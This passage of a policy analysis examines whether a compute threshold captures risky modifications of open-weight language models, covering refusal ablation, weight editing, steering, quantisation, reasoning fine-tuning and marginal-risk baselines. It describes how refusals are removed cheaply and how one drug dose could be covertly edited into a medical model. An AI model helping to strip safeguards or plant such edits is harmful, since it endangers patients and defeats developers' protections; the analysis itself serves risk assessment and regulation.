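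*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including those made on safety grounds, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is too vague. Each set had its own direction, and the safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled the rest. Pushing a model along any of these directions still produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and too much, but suppressing a direction left other components of refusal in place.

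If many directions can control refusal, a developer can't protect it by defending only one. If some components of refusal survive the modification, the model may still refuse certain kinds of request, so a safeguard test on a single subject could miss the change or exaggerate it. The model's surviving internal signal that a request is harmful might help a company hosting the model spot dangerous requests, but someone who removed the refusals and runs the model at home has no reason to look for it.

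The modification is at least easy to detect for anyone who tests for it, because refusals on plainly harmful requests fall so far.

### Rewriting a stored fact

A language model stores many facts as associations, such as the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris. Weight editing changes one by calculating an adjustment to a small part of the network, so that the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Ideally, the rest of the model stays the same.

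An edited model usually gives the new answer to the edited question and often to rewordings of it, but it is less reliable about what follows from the new fact. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may still recommend visiting the Louvre on the same afternoon. Edits can also disturb other facts about the same subject, and the damage tends to build up over many successive edits until the model's general ability suffers.

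Pacchiardi and colleagues extend their doubts about predicting the effects of fine-tuning to most knowledge-editing methods, so an original developer can't count on foreseeing these side effects either.

A single edit rarely adds much danger, since someone who wants a model to repeat a falsehood can write the falsehood themselves. The risk is greater when other people trust the model. Suppose someone changes the maximum dose of one drug in a medical assistant and passes the file on. The model's reasoning, comprehension and refusals would be intact, and a comparison of general behaviour would find almost no difference unless it included that drug. Measuring training compute would not reveal the change, and neither would most of the proposed alternatives. A hospital would do better to check where the file came from and compare it with the developer's copy, which would reveal even one altered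 weight.

### Steering and quantisation

Steering, which adjusts a model's activations while it runs, can produce much the same effect as ablation without changing the weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues class it, along with better prompts and tool use, as a technique that doesn't directly modify the model. By the same logic, writing a similar adjustment permanently into the weights would be a modification. They leave open how far a regulator should take account of such components around the model.

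Whether a model is edited or steered matters somewhat if the model is published. An edited file behaves differently for everyone who downloads it, whereas a steered model returns to normal unless the recipient also runs the steering software. But a company that offers a chatbot through a website could suppress refusals by steering every request on its own servers. Its customers would get the same answers as from an edited model, yet a rule that covers only modified weights would not apply. The rules on AI systems might apply, because they cover the whole product.

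Quantisation, by contrast, changes nearly every weight, but Pacchiardi and colleagues found that none of cost, compute or data describes the extent of the change. Rounding weights to 8 bits takes about as much arithmetic as rounding them to 4, but rounding to 4 discards much more information. The researchers expect quantisation mostly to make models worse, possibly so much that they can no longer do a wide range of tasks.

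*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, counts the original model's compute towards both quantised and distilled versions of it. The annex supports this for quantisation, which starts from existing weights, but not for distillation. The post's reading is better supported when the original developer makes the smaller version, because the Commission regards distillation, quantisation and merging by that developer as stages in the life of one model.

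An outsider who quantises a model adds almost nothing to its large training compute, so the one-third test doesn't make that person a provider. That is usually reasonable, since the modified model is rarely more capable than the original. But rounding a 7-billion-parameter model's weights from 16 bits to 4 cuts the file from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. If somebody has already removed the model's refusals, quantisation lets more people run that version.

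## How much capability small and large training runs add

Suppressing refusals or averaging two sets of weights takes almost no compute, but neither teaches a model much. Adding skill should take more work, and Pacchiardi and colleagues say it is much harder than removing skill. If adding skill also took a lot of compute, a compute threshold would miss people who weaken safeguards but still catch people who make a model more capable.

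### Measuring a gain in units of compute

Ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a translation test are not the same improvement, so comparing modifications requires a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain, which Williams and colleagues later considered as a criterion. If C is the compute used to train the original model, and C′ is what an unmodified model of the same family would have needed to match the modified model's score on some test, then

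compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Davidson and colleagues worked only from published results, which usually gave them just a lower limit on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

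They covered 14 techniques in detail. Most had gains above 5 and many were above 20, while the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training compute. These five all involve further training:

| Modification | Share of original compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a web browser | about 0.01% | over 13 on answering questions |
| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | about 0.1% | over 20 on facts, maths and dates |
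| Learning to follow instructions, with human ratings | about 0.31% | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | about 2.5% | about 10 on a range of tests |
| Training on carefully cleaned science text | about 10% | about 5 on science, over 67 on maths |

The gains don't rise steadily with the share of compute. Davidson and colleagues found that techniques with larger gains tended to take more compute, either in training or each time someone used the model. But a modifier who used a third of the original compute on more of the same pre-training could expect a gain of about 1.33 at best, since the total would be 1.33 times the original. All five modifications beat that on at least one test, though all five used far less compute than the one-third threshold.

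The gain of 3,900 is so large because extra pre-training is a poor way to teach a model to follow instructions, so an unmodified model would need an enormous amount of it to match a modified one. The figure applies only to that skill, and Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one test doesn't make a modification as useful overall as five times the compute. They had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the estimates were informative as a group. The models they tested are also old now.

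Some of the techniques need no training. Asking a model to work through a problem step by step produced a gain of more than 9 on many tests, and the only drawback was that each answer took about ten times as much computing.

### Reasoning from a thousand examples

A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024 and said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning. In early 2025, two groups got much of the effect with about a thousand examples, although researchers had widely believed that teaching a model to reason took tens of thousands or more.

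For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 59,000 questions, most of them in mathematics, and had a Google reasoning model write out a solution to each. They chose 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality, then used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour. Their main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 30-problem competition for strong school students. The original model solved 8 problems and the modified one 15, or 17 when the researchers made it keep working instead of stopping early.

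Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, fine-tuned the same model on 817 problems, with solutions written by people and by several other models. Its AIME score rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. Muennighoff and colleagues measured a starting score of 26.7% for the same model on the same 30 problems. They took one answer per problem, with no randomness, while Ye and colleagues averaged 16 random attempts. The testing procedure can therefore change a score on this test by ten points.

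Neither group states what share of the original model's training compute it used. Muennighoff and colleagues say the original model was pre-trained on trillions of tokens. Even if the total was only 2 trillion, seven chip-hours at 50% utilisation come to at most roughly one thirty-thousandth of the original compute.

DeepSeek used a more expensive method. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it started from its own pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and used reinforcement learning with a simple rule that rewarded correct answers in the right format, without examples from a stronger model. Over 10,400 updates, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. That run and the later stages that produced the finished model, R1, took 147,000 H800 chip-hours, which DeepSeek prices at $294,000. That figure excludes training the base model and preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

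A forum post, *How to update if pre-training is dead*, puts the pre-training of a later version of R1 at about 3×10²⁴ FLOP. If the original R1 started from the same pre-trained model, and an H800 is about as fast as an H100 at this kind of arithmetic, the 147,000 H800 hours come to 5% to 9% of that compute, depending on utilisation. DeepSeek was improving its own model, but it had published the base model's weights, so an outsider with $300,000 and the right staff could have tried the same thing.

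DeepSeek then had R1 write 800,000 examples and fine-tuned six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on them. Assuming 5,000 tokens per example and three passes, that is 12 billion tokens, or 0.6% of 2 trillion. DeepSeek also trained one of Alibaba's models with reinforcement learning, without any examples from R1. Several kinds of training can therefore be compared on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. MATH-500 is a set of competition math problems, and GPQA Diamond consists of 198 science questions on which experts with PhDs score about 70%.

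| Further training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| 1,000 chosen examples | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 examples | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |
| 800,000 examples from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |

Small differences in score mean little, because the models in the last two rows were trained from the pre-trained version and the others from the chat version, and the two research groups tested separately. Training on 59,000 examples instead of 1,000 took 56 times as much compute, and the model solved one more AIME problem, which is well within the margin of error. Training on 800,000 examples did seem to help on the AIME, though a different and stronger teacher model had written those examples.

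The choice of training examples can matter more than their number. When Muennighoff and colleagues picked 1,000 examples for variety but not difficulty, the trained model scored 26.7% on AIME, the same as with no training. Ye and colleagues report that training on 100,000 unselected maths solutions cut their model's average score over ten tests from 49.9% to 32.3%.

These experiments modified open-weight models from 2024, and there seem to be no published equivalents for those from 2026. Training on a thousand examples would probably add less capability now, because developers usually do this kind of training before release.

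### Hidden ability or a borrowed teacher

Muennighoff and colleagues think the model could already reason and their training only "activates" that ability. Alternatively, the modified model may have copied skills from a stronger one, whose training took a great deal of compute that isn't counted as part of the modification. If the ability was already there, the original developer could have found it before release by doing the same small training run, but a copied ability depends on what other people's models can do, which the developer can't test in advance.

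Ye and colleagues have the clearest evidence for hidden ability. They fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B, an earlier model with the same architecture and number of parameters but poorer pre-training data, especially in maths and code, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on the AIME, against 57.1% for the newer model. Because the examples were identical, most of the difference must have come from what the two models had learned before fine-tuning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also concludes that reasoning ability is latent in the pre-trained weights, but it relies on the s1 experiment and so isn't separate evidence.

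Only 53.6% of the solutions in the s1 training set were correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn how to work through a problem. The model could hardly have learned much new mathematics from a set in which nearly half the solutions were wrong, but it could have learned to work for longer and check itself.

The filtering experiment by O'Brien and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Training on 305 million tokens of biology text, probably far more than either reasoning group used, didn't fully make up for what their models had never learned. Whether a small run works seems to depend on whether the model already has the relevant knowledge.

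DeepSeek's reinforcement learning without a teacher also supports the idea that the ability was already hidden in the model. However, any model pre-trained after reasoning models became popular may have been trained on their answers from the web. To check this, DeepSeek used Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1. Reinforcement learning alone took it to 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary chat version. This gain is much smaller than the ones above, and DeepSeek's early attempts with a model of the same size consistently failed to improve the score.

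The evidence for borrowing comes from the last two rows of the table. DeepSeek had the 32-billion-parameter model practise for more than 10,000 updates, or over five million attempted answers at its stated settings. The model then scored 47.0% on AIME. The same model reached 72.6% after training on R1's examples. Even if the ability to score the extra 25 points was already in the model's weights, practice alone didn't bring it out, and R1's examples did.

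The scores that Muennighoff and colleagues collected for other models contain a similar pattern. They list four 32-billion-parameter models that learned from a single teacher, which can be set beside their teachers' own AIME scores:

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Examples | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0% | 17,000 | 43.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 60.0% | 1,000 | 56.7% |
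| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 17,000 | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 800,000 | 72.6% |

Every student model scored below its teacher, and better teachers had better students. The number of training examples predicted the students' ranking less well, since the student trained on 1,000 examples beat one trained on 17,000. Four models and 30 problems are too few to settle much, but if training had only brought out abilities the students already had, the teacher's quality should have mattered less.

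Both explanations are probably partly right. A model may learn from a good teacher's solutions how to use knowledge it already has, and it may learn more from better solutions. Ye and colleagues tested this by training on the same 500 problems with solutions of five levels of quality, and the best solutions led to AIME scores about 15 points higher than the worst. A cleaner test would change only the teacher and keep the model, problems and solution length fixed, but nobody seems to have published one.

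The Commission doesn't count the teacher's compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest a correction that regulators could make without knowing that figure. They estimate that reusing an existing model in this way can cut the compute a developer needs by up to about ten times, and they want regulators to account for the saving. Davidson and colleagues gave a similar figure, a gain of about 10, for learning from a larger model. But multiplying the compute of DeepSeek's distillation run by ten would raise it from 0.6% to 6%, still well short of the one-third threshold.

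### Compute spent outside the training run

Training compute also leaves out much of the work behind a small run. Ye and colleagues chose their 817 problems from tens of millions. They first had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt the problems and discarded those it solved. If the model made two 1,000-token attempts at each of 10 million problems, this filtering took about 2.8×10²⁰ FLOP, more than 20 times as much as the s1 training run. That is still less than a thousandth of the original model's training compute, so counting it wouldn't bring the modifier near any limit under discussion.

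More computing is used later, every time somebody runs the model. On a set of maths competition problems from 2024, R1 wrote 8,793 tokens of working per problem on average and solved 61.8%. GPT-4o, which answers directly, wrote 711 and solved 24.7%. Part of the gain from reasoning training therefore comes from using more computing on each answer. That doesn't explain the whole gain, because letting GPT-4o answer each problem from the AIME, a maths competition, 64 times and taking the most common answer only raised its score from 9.3% to 13.4%.

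This extra computing limits casual use more than misuse, because someone who wants the answer to one difficult question can wait an hour for it.

### Whether the gains hold elsewhere

A model can do well on a test because it has seen the questions. Muennighoff and colleagues removed examples that overlapped with their test questions, but they couldn't check what Alibaba had used in pre-training, and the 2024 AIME problems were public by then. DeepSeek therefore also tested R1 on the 2025 competition, which took place after R1 was trained. The gain in mathematics looks genuine, because R1 solved 75% of the 2025 problems, compared with 79.8% of the 2024 problems, while DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, V3, solved about 22%.

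The added capability spreads unevenly to other subjects. Ye and colleagues trained their model only on mathematics, but its score on GPQA's science questions rose from 48.0% to 66.7%, and its score on another test of university-level science rose from 41.2% to 44.9%. Scores on Chinese exams also rose, although the training set contained no Chinese.

A single test can give a misleading measure of the capability that a modification adds. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the AIME, three times GPT-4o's score. But GPT-4o scored 49.9% on GPQA to the small model's 33.8%, and about twice as high on programming problems. The small model was not the more capable of the two overall, yet judged by the AIME alone, its compute-equivalent gain would be enormous, because it outscored a far larger unmodified model.

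Reinforcement learning also improves larger models unevenly, though to a lesser degree. DeepSeek's R1 had a competitive programming rating of 2029, that of a strong competitor, against an average 1134 for V3. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real faults from software projects, R1 solved 49.2% and V3 42.0%. Contest problems suit reinforcement learning because a program can check their answers, while ordinary software work is messier. The version of R1 trained only with reinforcement learning scored 46.6% on following instructions, compared with V3's 86.1%, and DeepSeek needed further stages of training to fix that.

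None of the groups measured dangerous skills. GPQA comes closest, since it includes biology and chemistry, but answering a multiple-choice question is very different from getting a procedure to work. Some dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a test computer, resemble contest problems because a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. Reasoning training that uses little compute could plausibly help a lot with these tasks, and the maths results are a reason for concern. They are weaker evidence about laboratory work, where checking an answer requires equipment and takes weeks.

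### Modifiers who outspend the original developer

At the other extreme, some firms use more compute to modify a model than its developer used to train it. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor, launched Composer 2, a coding model built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese firm Moonshot AI. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, Cursor's vice president Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training. Moonshot confirmed the arrangement in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced.

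By Robinson's figures, Cursor used three times the original compute, which is nine times the EU limit of one third. Composer 2.5 followed in May on the same base, and Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) gives Cursor's share of the total as 85%, which would be almost six times the original compute. Both figures come from Cursor but were reported second-hand, and it isn't clear exactly which operations Cursor counted. They are so far above the EU limit that this uncertainty wouldn't change whether Cursor exceeded it.

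The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor spent the compute in two phases. Cursor first pre-trained the model further on a mix of data with a lot of code, which deepened its knowledge. It then used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model practised software tasks with the same tools it would use in the editor. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reports that Composer 2 scored 61.7 on one test of programming agents, up from 47.9 for Composer 1.5, and 73.7 on another, up from 65.9.

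Those figures compare Composer 2 with Cursor's previous model. Measuring what the modification added would require Kimi K2.5's scores on the same tests, run in the same way. Without those scores, there is no measured gain for a modification that used 300% of the original compute, even though the gain from one that used a thirty-thousandth is well documented.

Cursor published one result that bears on the question of hidden ability. Reinforcement learning may simply make a model more consistent at picking solutions it could already find. Its average score would then rise, but its best score over several attempts at a task would stay about the same. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that both scores rose, which suggests that the model learned new ways of solving problems. He also reports that the extra pre-training reliably improved the results of the reinforcement learning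 that followed. Heavy compute seems to have added capability here that training on a thousand examples wouldn't have.

It is less clear whether the additional training made Composer 2 more dangerous. A model that is better at repairing software may also be better at finding faults to exploit, and none of the published scores measure that. Composer 2 may be a false alarm under the one-third test, or a modification that a regulator ought to examine. Testing its hacking ability before and after the training would answer the question, and Cursor is well placed to do so.

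Adapting a model to a new language is a better candidate for a large, harmless run. Training on Icelandic novels, newspapers and parliamentary debates adds very little knowledge that could help anyone cause serious harm, at least compared with what the model had already read in English. The main effect on risk is that people who speak only Icelandic can now use what the model already knew.

Such a run would seldom cross the one-third line, though. For a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, a third is 667 billion tokens, far more text than exists in Icelandic. To reach that, a modifier would have to repeat the text many times, generate synthetic text, or start from a small base model. False alarms would come from adaptations to widely spoken languages, which have enough text. It is reasonable to assume that these runs are harmless, but this seems to be untested, as there appears to be no published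 case that both states the share of compute and tests for dangerous capabilities before and after.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

A finished model can also be more capable than one trained with more compute. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train. Every earlier numbered GPT had used more compute than the one before.

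Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI spent its compute differently. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, meaning all the training that follows. The techniques behind reasoning models then made post-training far more productive, and Epoch AI estimates that they let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match one with $200 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget. In Davidson and colleagues' terms, that is a gain of about 10 from a stage that costs a tenth as much as the pre-training before it. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure rough because it rests on limited data and varies from test to test.

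The estimate that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 comes from outside OpenAI, which hasn't published either figure, and it covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. It also notes that if a larger model wrote training data for a smaller one, it's debatable whether the larger model's compute should count. Under a broad enough definition, GPT-5 might rank above GPT-4.5, as expected. But that definition would include compute spread over a firm's whole research budget, which a regulator can't measure for a single model, let alone for a modification.

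tmychow's newsletter post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses the Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024 to estimate how scores rise with pre-training compute. The models range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months, so their training methods should be similar. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, did at least as well as that trend predicts, so it wasn't a failure of scaling. But smaller models trained in newer ways had become better at the work customers wanted. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch AI analyst who believes that OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

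### Where the slope is steep and where it is flat

In the Llama 3 comparison, compute works as a proxy for general ability when the method stays roughly constant and the amount of compute varies. Compute also tracks ability among DeepSeek's four distilled Qwen models, which were all trained on the same examples. In order of size, from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, they scored 28.9%, 55.5%, 69.7% and 72.6% on AIME. But the one-third test would barely distinguish between them, because a larger model needs more compute for both the original training and the modification, so size largely cancels out of the share.

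A model's general ability seems to rise slowly with the compute used to modify it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning improves a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the original training compute. That share is close to the largest that Heim and Koessler knew of in 2024, so the estimate may rest on very few models. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended that American rules start counting fine-tuning at 15%, which is less than half the EU's limit.

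Particular skills follow a different curve. Most of the improvement on the AIME came from the first thousand examples, the next 58,000 added almost nothing, and further gains depended on the teacher model. On this curve, a regulator can learn little from compute beyond whether the modifier has done any training. A dangerous skill could follow either curve, probably depending on how much of the subject the base model already knows, which a regulator can't learn from a count of operations.

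The missing experiment would be to modify one base model by a single method, using amounts of compute from a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute up to the full amount, measure general ability and dangerous skills at each size, and then repeat the series with other methods. For the 7-billion-parameter model from the first section, a run equal to the original training would take about 47,000 hours on H100 chips at 50% utilisation. With five smaller runs, each a tenth the size of the last, the compute for one method would cost about $105,000 at $2 an hour. Results from so small a model might not carry over to the largest ones, since reinforcement learning did little for DeepSeek's first small models, but they would still be more evidence than the Commission had when it chose a third as its threshold.

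## How much risk a modified model adds to what is already available

To judge how much risk a modification creates, a regulator would need to know what people could do before it, even if the regulator knew exactly how much skill each amount of compute adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) defines marginal risk as the additional risk society faces because of open models, relative to existing technologies, closed models or some other reference point. For a modified model, the choice of reference point can decide whether the added risk is large or zero.

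### Three baselines for one modification

The released baseline is the original model with its safeguards working. The stripped baseline is the same model, assuming somebody will remove the safeguards. The available baseline is the best of what people can already use, including other models, search engines and textbooks.

Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model that usually refuses to help with hacking. Testers give it 100 tasks that would help someone break into a network, and it gives useful help on 5. One person removes its refusals with a two-minute training run, and the score rises to 60, because the model could already do those tasks. Another person does the same and then trains the model on hacking for months, which raises the score to 70. The best alternative available to download, an older model whose refusals somebody removed last year, scores 55.

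| Baseline | Score | Added by removing refusals | Added by removing refusals and training on hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 5 | 55 | 65 |
| Stripped | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Available | 55 | 5 | 15 |

The two-minute run adds a lot, nothing or a little, although it produces the same model in every row.

The available baseline also rises once someone uploads the stripped model, because everyone can then download a model that scores 60. Repeating the two-minute run and uploading a second copy adds nothing, and the heavily trained version now adds 10 points instead of 15. Measured against the released baseline, each of a thousand identical copies would count as adding 55 points, even though the last 999 added nothing.

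Besides a model's scores, risk depends on who wants to do harm and how well others can defend themselves. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a six-step method from the paper that defined marginal risk. The steps are to identify the threat, the existing risk, the existing defences, the evidence that releasing the weights adds to the risk, how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and what remains uncertain. For scam emails, the existing risk is high, and a spam filter works much the same way whoever wrote the message, so a model that has stopped refusing to write them may add little. The 2024 paper also reviewed earlier work on the misuse of open models and often found the evidence lacking.

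Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, prefer to measure marginal risk for harms that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks. They want the increase stated in absolute terms because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### Where each baseline puts the risk

Under the stripped baseline, the risk comes from the base model's capability and the developer's decision to publish it. Removing the refusals counts as adding no risk, because the developer should have expected someone to do it. The modifier's compute matters only if it makes the model more capable. This baseline is the most favourable one for the one-third test, although small runs can sometimes add capability too. It also fits the Commission's practice of ignoring safeguards when it decides whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk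 class.

Measured against the released baseline, a tiny training run can account for most of the added risk. In the example, 55 of the 65 points that the second person added came from the two minutes spent removing refusals. The imbalance probably grows as models improve. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, cites evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between models with and without refusals widens as models get larger. In preliminary tests by Hossain and colleagues, refusals were also no harder to remove from larger models.

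A stripped model is a fair baseline only if the developer planned for stripping. Concordia AI and Z.AI would allow full open release only when the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions. A developer that follows this rule has already accounted for the two-minute run. But if a developer tested only the version that refuses harmful requests, and the law excuses the modifier because stripping was foreseeable, nobody has assessed the stripped model.

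It also suits downloaded weights better than hosted models. A customer who weakens a model's safeguards through a developer's fine-tuning service gets a version that other people can't download and that the developer can shut down, so the released baseline is more accurate for hosted models.

The available baseline can understate added risk when several people act at once. Suppose ten people plan to upload stripped copies of the same model. Each can truthfully say that their own copy adds nothing because nine others will upload one anyway, yet together they add 5 points. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar problem among AI companies, where each may behave recklessly because it includes the systems it expects from competitors in its baseline. A regulator could avoid this by leaving other stripped copies of the same model out of the baseline, which would make each of the ten people responsible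 for the 5 points.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI made comparisons relevant to all three baselines. Wallace and colleagues produced versions trained for biology and hacking, and another that had simply stopped refusing requests. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. At $2 per GPU-hour and 50% utilisation, $1 million buys about 9×10²³ FLOP.

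In biology, the size of the gain depended heavily on the baseline. On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the version trained for biology beat the experts' score of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and the use of a web browser. On those long-form questions, the modified model was within the margin of error of three other open-weight models, so it showed no clear gain over what was already available. It did somewhat better on other tests, including a set from the non-profit SecureBio on which it averaged about 3 to 5 points more than a DeepSeek model with browsing.

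The released model never refused the hacking test tasks, so removing its safeguards could not improve its results on them. Specialised training improved its results on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. On simulated networks, every model, including OpenAI's closed model o3, failed every time unless the testers gave it hints.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the maliciously fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" level in either field. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful extra help to create known threats. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched gpt-oss or came close.

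The comparison has errors in both directions. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so it probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them. But it also used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker could get from a closed model. An attacker using the public service would have to get around its safeguards without losing the account, so they would probably get less harmful help from o3 than the comparison assumed. That would mean gpt-oss adds more risk than the comparison showed. OpenAI was also judging a release it wanted to make, though it published the results and brought in outside testers.

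### A laboratory trial with novices

A model can do well on biology questions without enabling anyone to carry out laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without human guidance on five tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. One randomly chosen group could use the internet but no language models. The other group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that companies use to screen conversations.

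The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce this difference. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%). Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

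So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial compared having AI with not having it, so it didn't measure what any modification adds, but it does suggest a rough upper limit. If a model with its refusals removed helps a novice only modestly compared with having no model, then removing the refusals added at most that much, unless the original model left novices worse off than having no model. This limit applies only to novices, these tasks and models of about that strength.

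Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, because newer biology models make fewer mistakes and people will get better at using AI. A trained biologist might also gain more or less than a novice. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so there is no direct evidence on whether the most that AI can help has increased.

### Government tests of open-weight models

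The evidence on hacking is more recent. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the leading open-weight model in June 2026, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap between open-weight and closed models was six to ten months.

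The size of the gap depends on the test. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on short tasks, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found it was about eight months behind on a broader set of benchmarks.

AISI says DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task during testing, but not often enough to matter. A joint British and American evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 similarly found that the model's safeguards did not block work on exploits or offensive operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. At least in hacking, the released version of such a model is almost as risky as one with its refusals removed. Nearly all the risk was there when the developer published the weights.

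The Kimi K3 results also show how quickly the available baseline can rise. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 step 11, on what appears to be the same simulated network. In June, a modified GLM-5.2 that reached step 14 would have been ahead of every open-weight model, but it would have fallen behind once Moonshot released Kimi K3 for anyone to download. A regulator using the available baseline would have to set a date for the comparison, and a modifier could avoid duties by waiting for a stronger release.

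The leading US models averaged 28.5 steps, so an open-weight model could still become much more dangerous. Those US models are closed, and their developers can monitor users and close accounts, so they shouldn't count fully as already available. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. A modification that took Kimi K3 from step 17 to step 28 would remove much of that time, and here the modifier's compute could matter. The tests are limited because the simulated network had no active defenders and AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models.

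### Who uses weakened copies

The added risk also depends on how many people use a modified model, and there is little evidence about this. People have published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models, but the original developers can't see who runs them or why.

A more capable model can be downloaded less often than a weaker one. CAISI reports that one month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10% as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same stage, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. Yet it scored 40.0 on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, compared with R1's 16.7. A copy of Kimi K2 Thinking with its safeguards removed would give each user more help with hacking than a similar copy of R1, but it might reach far fewer people. The download counts don't cover modified copies or files that people share privately.

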